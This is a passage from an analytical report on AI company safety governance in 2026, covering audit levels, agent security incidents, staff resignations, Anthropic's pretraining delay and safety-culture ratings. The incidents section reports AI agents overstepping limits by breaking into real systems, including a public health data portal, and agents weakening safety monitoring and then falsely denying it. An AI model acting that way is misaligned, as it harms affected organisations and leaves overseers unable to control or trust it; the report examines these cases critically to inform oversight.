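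METR has published criticisms, so it is hard to believe that friendship has silenced it. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR has no equivalent of the power NIH has through its grants. It can only publish an unfavourable review and hope that somebody acts on it.

Even if AI companies cooperated fully, current audit methods would leave room for doubt. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The best current practice reaches only the first, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The authors recommend the second as the next goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an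 audit. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and SaferAI. This gives them an interest in more auditing, but it also makes their low opinion of existing audits more credible.

### Break-ins by AI agents

Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all three happened during tests of hacking ability, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the system connected to the real internet.

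Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, and it was discovered because an outsider was about to look at the records. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny helps, even by a body that cannot give orders. The wider search is reassuring, although the reading was done by a Claude model that might share the blind spots of the models it was checking.

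A separate incident occurred at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then routine in such tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the testers intended and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For the test, the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

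Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents. Recording a fault is better than hiding it, but Anthropic, like NASA with the O-rings, knew about the faults and carried on without a reliable remedy.

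Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

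On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Without one, OpenAI cannot yet predict when the same thing will happen again.

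The number of published cases is a poor guide to which company is more careful, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Nobody has published how many tasks each company's agents performed, so no one can calculate comparable rates. The three months before Australia learned of the breach are easier to judge. Whatever OpenAI needed to investigate, the people responsible for the data could not protect it or look for further damage until they knew about the breach.

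### Two resignations

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but considered current models low-risk.

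By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

People who resign from well-paid jobs over safety are probably sincere. But two resignations cannot show how common their opinions are, because colleagues who disagree have no reason to say so publicly. Robinson's complaint deserves extra weight because his job gave him a close view of how OpenAI assessed danger. OpenAI could best answer it by listing the dates when it slowed down and what it gave up each time.

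Coxon and Hubinger disagreed more about what to do than about the danger. Both thought extinction was a real possibility, but one left the company and the other kept working there. A staff survey that measured only how worried people were might not detect this difference.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

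This delay is the closest any AI company has come to the 1974 halt in genetic engineering, because Anthropic gave up time on its main product before any catastrophe had happened. The summer's break-ins may still have influenced the decision, since the company had blamed them on weaknesses in security and alignment, which the delay is meant to improve. If so, the delay was a response to precursors, as the Montreal Protocol was, but that would not make it less worthwhile.

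Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by waiting that long. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks. The estimated effect is so small because rivals would keep working and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues.

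Unlike the 1974 halt, Anthropic's delay bound no other company. It could have a larger effect if rivals copied it, or if Anthropic used the extra weeks to develop security and alignment methods that others adopted.

Anthropic may also have wanted to improve its reputation. Amodei made the announcement less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, in an essay that proposed new laws, and a reputation for caution helps a company with both investors and lawmakers. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that training would otherwise have started in November. METR's embedded staff may be able to, and their confirmation would make the claim much stronger.

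Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models. He presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had removed its commitments to pause on its own, but it still chose to do so. Anyone predicting the company's conduct from its framework would have expected less caution. Without those commitments, its executives could also have started training in November as planned.

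### No sound measure of safety culture

There is no sound measure of safety culture at AI companies. Nobody seems to have run an independent staff survey with the same questions at each of the leading companies, and outsiders cannot see how often employees report dangers or what happens afterwards. Mowshowitz, a close observer of the industry, calls Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate, which may well be right but is one person's judgement.

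Stelling and colleagues scored risk culture, and eight of the twelve companies got 10 per cent or less. NVIDIA came first with 75 per cent for writing that it embeds awareness of risk in daily work and holds regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50 per cent for requiring training in information security. xAI also got 50 per cent, partly for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The IAEA's advisers would have called these tangible signs at best, and a company's statement that it holds drills does not show that anyone takes them seriously.

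The scores for letting staff speak up have a firmer basis, because a company either promises protection or does not. Anthropic and G42 scored highest, at 90 per cent. Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting violations, protection from retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising protection from retaliation. These scores do not measure whether staff use the policies.

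The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators, and AI Lab Watch both look beyond the companies' frameworks, but these wider ratings do not solve the problem. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 per cent and 21 per cent. The difference is legitimate because the ratings measure different things, but it shows how much a company's rank depends on what the raters choose to count.

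Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, read records of decisions and reassess safety culture periodically. These methods would come much closer to measuring habits. For example, an auditor could pick a dozen past warnings and trace who received each one and what they did about it.

Better measurement could encourage companies to treat culture as something they can install. Kroll and colleagues warn against this, citing sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system. They argue that culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but that it cannot carry out those actions. Pressure to hurry can also weaken culture. The US Navy's submarine *Scorpion* was lost after the Navy cut safety work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner.

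Appointing official critics has similar limits. In experiments on teams, an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew that the dissent was not genuine. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department, and its stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

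Kroll and colleagues reject the debate about AI and human extinction because they think it distracts from how harm arises in existing systems. The disasters they study mostly involved dangers that somebody already understood, so these cases offer less help with finding a danger that nobody has imagined. Their lessons about warnings apply to both kinds of danger, because an organisation that overrules people who describe a fault in today's product is unlikely to listen to them about a future one.

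Letting staff raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive and to accept the losses from stopping work. The US Navy did this on its aircraft carriers, where a junior sailor could halt flying. Most AI companies promise their staff much less. NVIDIA's framework mentions risk teams with the authority to intervene but does not spell out their roles.
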